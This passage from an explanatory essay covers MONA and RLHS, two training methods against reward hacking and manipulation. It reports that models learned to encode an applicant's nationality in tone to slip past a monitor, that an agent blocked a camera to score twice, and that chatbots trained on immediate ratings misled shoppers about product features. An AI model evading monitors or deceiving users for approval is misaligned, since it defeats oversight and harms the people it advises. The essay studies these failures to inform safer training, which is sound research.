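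In the loan task, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt, which allowed it to treat the two applications differently. Changing the nationality on the application greatly reduced this model's score, confirming that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change had no effect on the MONA model.

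The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

None of these environments contains a user whose preferences can change, so they are relevant to manipulation partly by analogy. The closest is a variation on the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the researchers used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The model being trained learned once more to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Training was still myopic, but the approval now depended on what another decision-maker did after reading the text. An assistant would have a similar incentive to steer the user if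 its approval depended on what the user did after reading its advice.

### What the forecast costs

By design, a MONA system usually gets less measured reward than an ordinary one. This may do no harm when the measured reward is wrong, as in the programming task, but when it is right, the system misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players thought was a blunder until it helped win the game. MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. In a feed, the equivalent might be an unusual series of videos that gives someone a lasting interest in jazz, though no editor would have predicted it.

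The loss in performance depends on the forecast. The researchers prove that a perfect forecast leads to the best possible policy, and that if the approval equals the reward a given expert policy would go on to earn, the trained system does at least as well as that expert. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

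*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a learned model supplies the approval. In the data that the original researchers released for the camera task, a neural network trained the ordinary way blocked the camera 91.5% of the time. A network trained with MONA and perfect approval never blocked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed these figures from the released files, not by rerunning the experiment. He then trained classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. His best agent never hacked but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

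That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent had hardly learned anything. Its failure to hack is therefore weak evidence of safety. The approval also used a classifier trained to recognise the hack, but MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when nobody can recognise the hack.

In MONA, the overseer's forecast replaces a user baseline. MONA removes the path to reward through Alice's later preferences, and nobody has to measure what she wanted before she met her assistant to establish this. But to approve a reply about her diet, the overseer has to predict how she will respond and decide which outcome would be good for her. If the forecast comes from an expert policy, that policy serves as a reference policy.

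### Rating a purchase before it arrives

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which course to take. They think ordinary feedback comes too early. Someone who rates such a conversation at the end is rating the outcome they expect, and the chatbot can raise that expectation without improving the outcome.

They describe this with two averages. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the actual state of the world (such as which features a television has) and $\theta$ the user's preferences. $EU$ is how well things can be expected to turn out for the user. The ratings before and after the outcome then correspond to

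$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

The first average is over the user's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot influences. The second is over the predictions $P^W$ of a world model, a system that simulates what happens next. The user's state of mind still appears in the second average because it affects what they decide to buy.

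Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the feature a shopper needs. In this invented example, the television is worth 1 to her with the feature and −1 without it. If the chatbot makes her 95% sure that it has the feature, she expects a value of 0.9 and gives a high rating, but her purchase is worth −0.6 on average. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. The false assurance therefore earns a higher rating than the truth if she gives feedback before delivery, but a lower one on average if she gives it afterward.

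Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. The researchers therefore simulate them, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After a simulated shopper makes a choice, the world model shows whether the product meets their requirement. The evaluator compares this conversation with another only after seeing that outcome. Errors in the world model don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead anyone, as long as the model's predictions don't depend on what the chatbot said. Developers can arrange this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If they left it in, the chatbot's claims might influence the predictions too.

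### What hindsight changed

In the shopping task, each customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest product that meets it. Buying something that doesn't meet it scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The researchers trained small language models, with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B playing the customer and the evaluator. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

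| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight, large world model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

PPO trains against a learned reward model, and DPO trains directly on the comparisons. With either method, training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers liked very much but that left them much worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one conversation, this chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the listing didn't give the resolution. The hindsight-trained chatbot correctly recommended one at $1,438. Still, its customers' utility was 0.18, not far above the 0 they would get by ignoring the chatbot and leaving.

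Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each got a shopping task with a set requirement and questioned one of two trained chatbots by choosing from a few prepared questions. They then decided whether to buy something and rated the service. Buyers next learned whether their purchase met the requirement. All participants then rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product.

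| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings could not have distinguished the misleading one from the more honest one. The study is limited because it used only ten shopping scenarios, the purchases weren't real, and participants typically finished in five minutes. But the difference after the outcome is large, and the mechanism is plausible.

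People giving feedback in hindsight see how their choice turned out, but not what they missed. In one failure the researchers report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot, trained on hindsight feedback, mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. It would arrive with adjustable racks, and the customer would be satisfied. To notice the problem, an evaluator has to know what the customer could have bought instead, which means comparing the chatbot's reply with a reference action.

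### When the later judge has changed too

Liang and colleagues model the preferences $\theta$ as fixed. If the chatbot can change them, the person judging the outcome does so with preferences the chatbot helped shape, so hindsight feedback has the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' final reward.

Feedback given in hindsight is more reliable when the user can check the outcome without relying on the system. A chatbot can persuade a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, but it can't change the number of pixels, and she can find out the real resolution without asking it. If she still wants 8K when the television arrives, her later judgement is better informed than her first and no less her own. Waiting longer before asking for her feedback also helps, because she has more chances to discover a fault. But someone who learns how an investment performed only from the assistant that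 recommended it may be misled about the result as well as the recommendation.

After months of fast food, Alice may know everything relevant about its effects and still approve of the diet, because the assistant has changed what she cares about. A longer delay made the judgement of the television more reliable, but it can make Alice's less reliable because it gives the assistant more time to influence her.

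Many cases fall between the two. A salesperson might talk a customer out of wanting 8K by explaining that nobody can see the difference on a small screen, or by making her feel that only snobs care about resolution. Either way, she is satisfied with a cheaper television. The experiments avoid this problem because the customer's requirement, called the user baseline, is recorded before the conversation starts and the purchase is scored against it. A customer who bought a cheaper television on honest advice would therefore also score −1.

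Simulated hindsight is less exposed to the objection than real hindsight. The evaluator in RLHS is a language model with the requirement in its prompt. It also reads the conversation and may be swayed by it, but it doesn't simulate months of changing tastes. It therefore works somewhat like the frozen click predictor, and a chatbot gets no reward for slowly changing a user's values, because the simulation leaves such changes out. A more realistic simulator, in which customers come to like what the chatbot steers them towards, could bring the incentive back. Real surveys taken weeks later include these changes, so the objection applies in full to the "long-term user satisfaction" that OpenAI promised to weight heavily.

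Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and consider hindsight feedback riskier than approval of single steps for future systems that are much more capable than people. They think rewarding outcomes encourages strategies that achieve good-looking outcomes in ways nobody understands, as in the loan task with the frozen decision-maker. They would rather have an overseer judge each step in advance and use other methods against deception within a step. That seems right for slow changes in what people want, where later approval is least trustworthy. For false claims about products, I find the case for hindsight feedback stronger, because an overseer who judges in advance may believe the claim as readily as the customer does.
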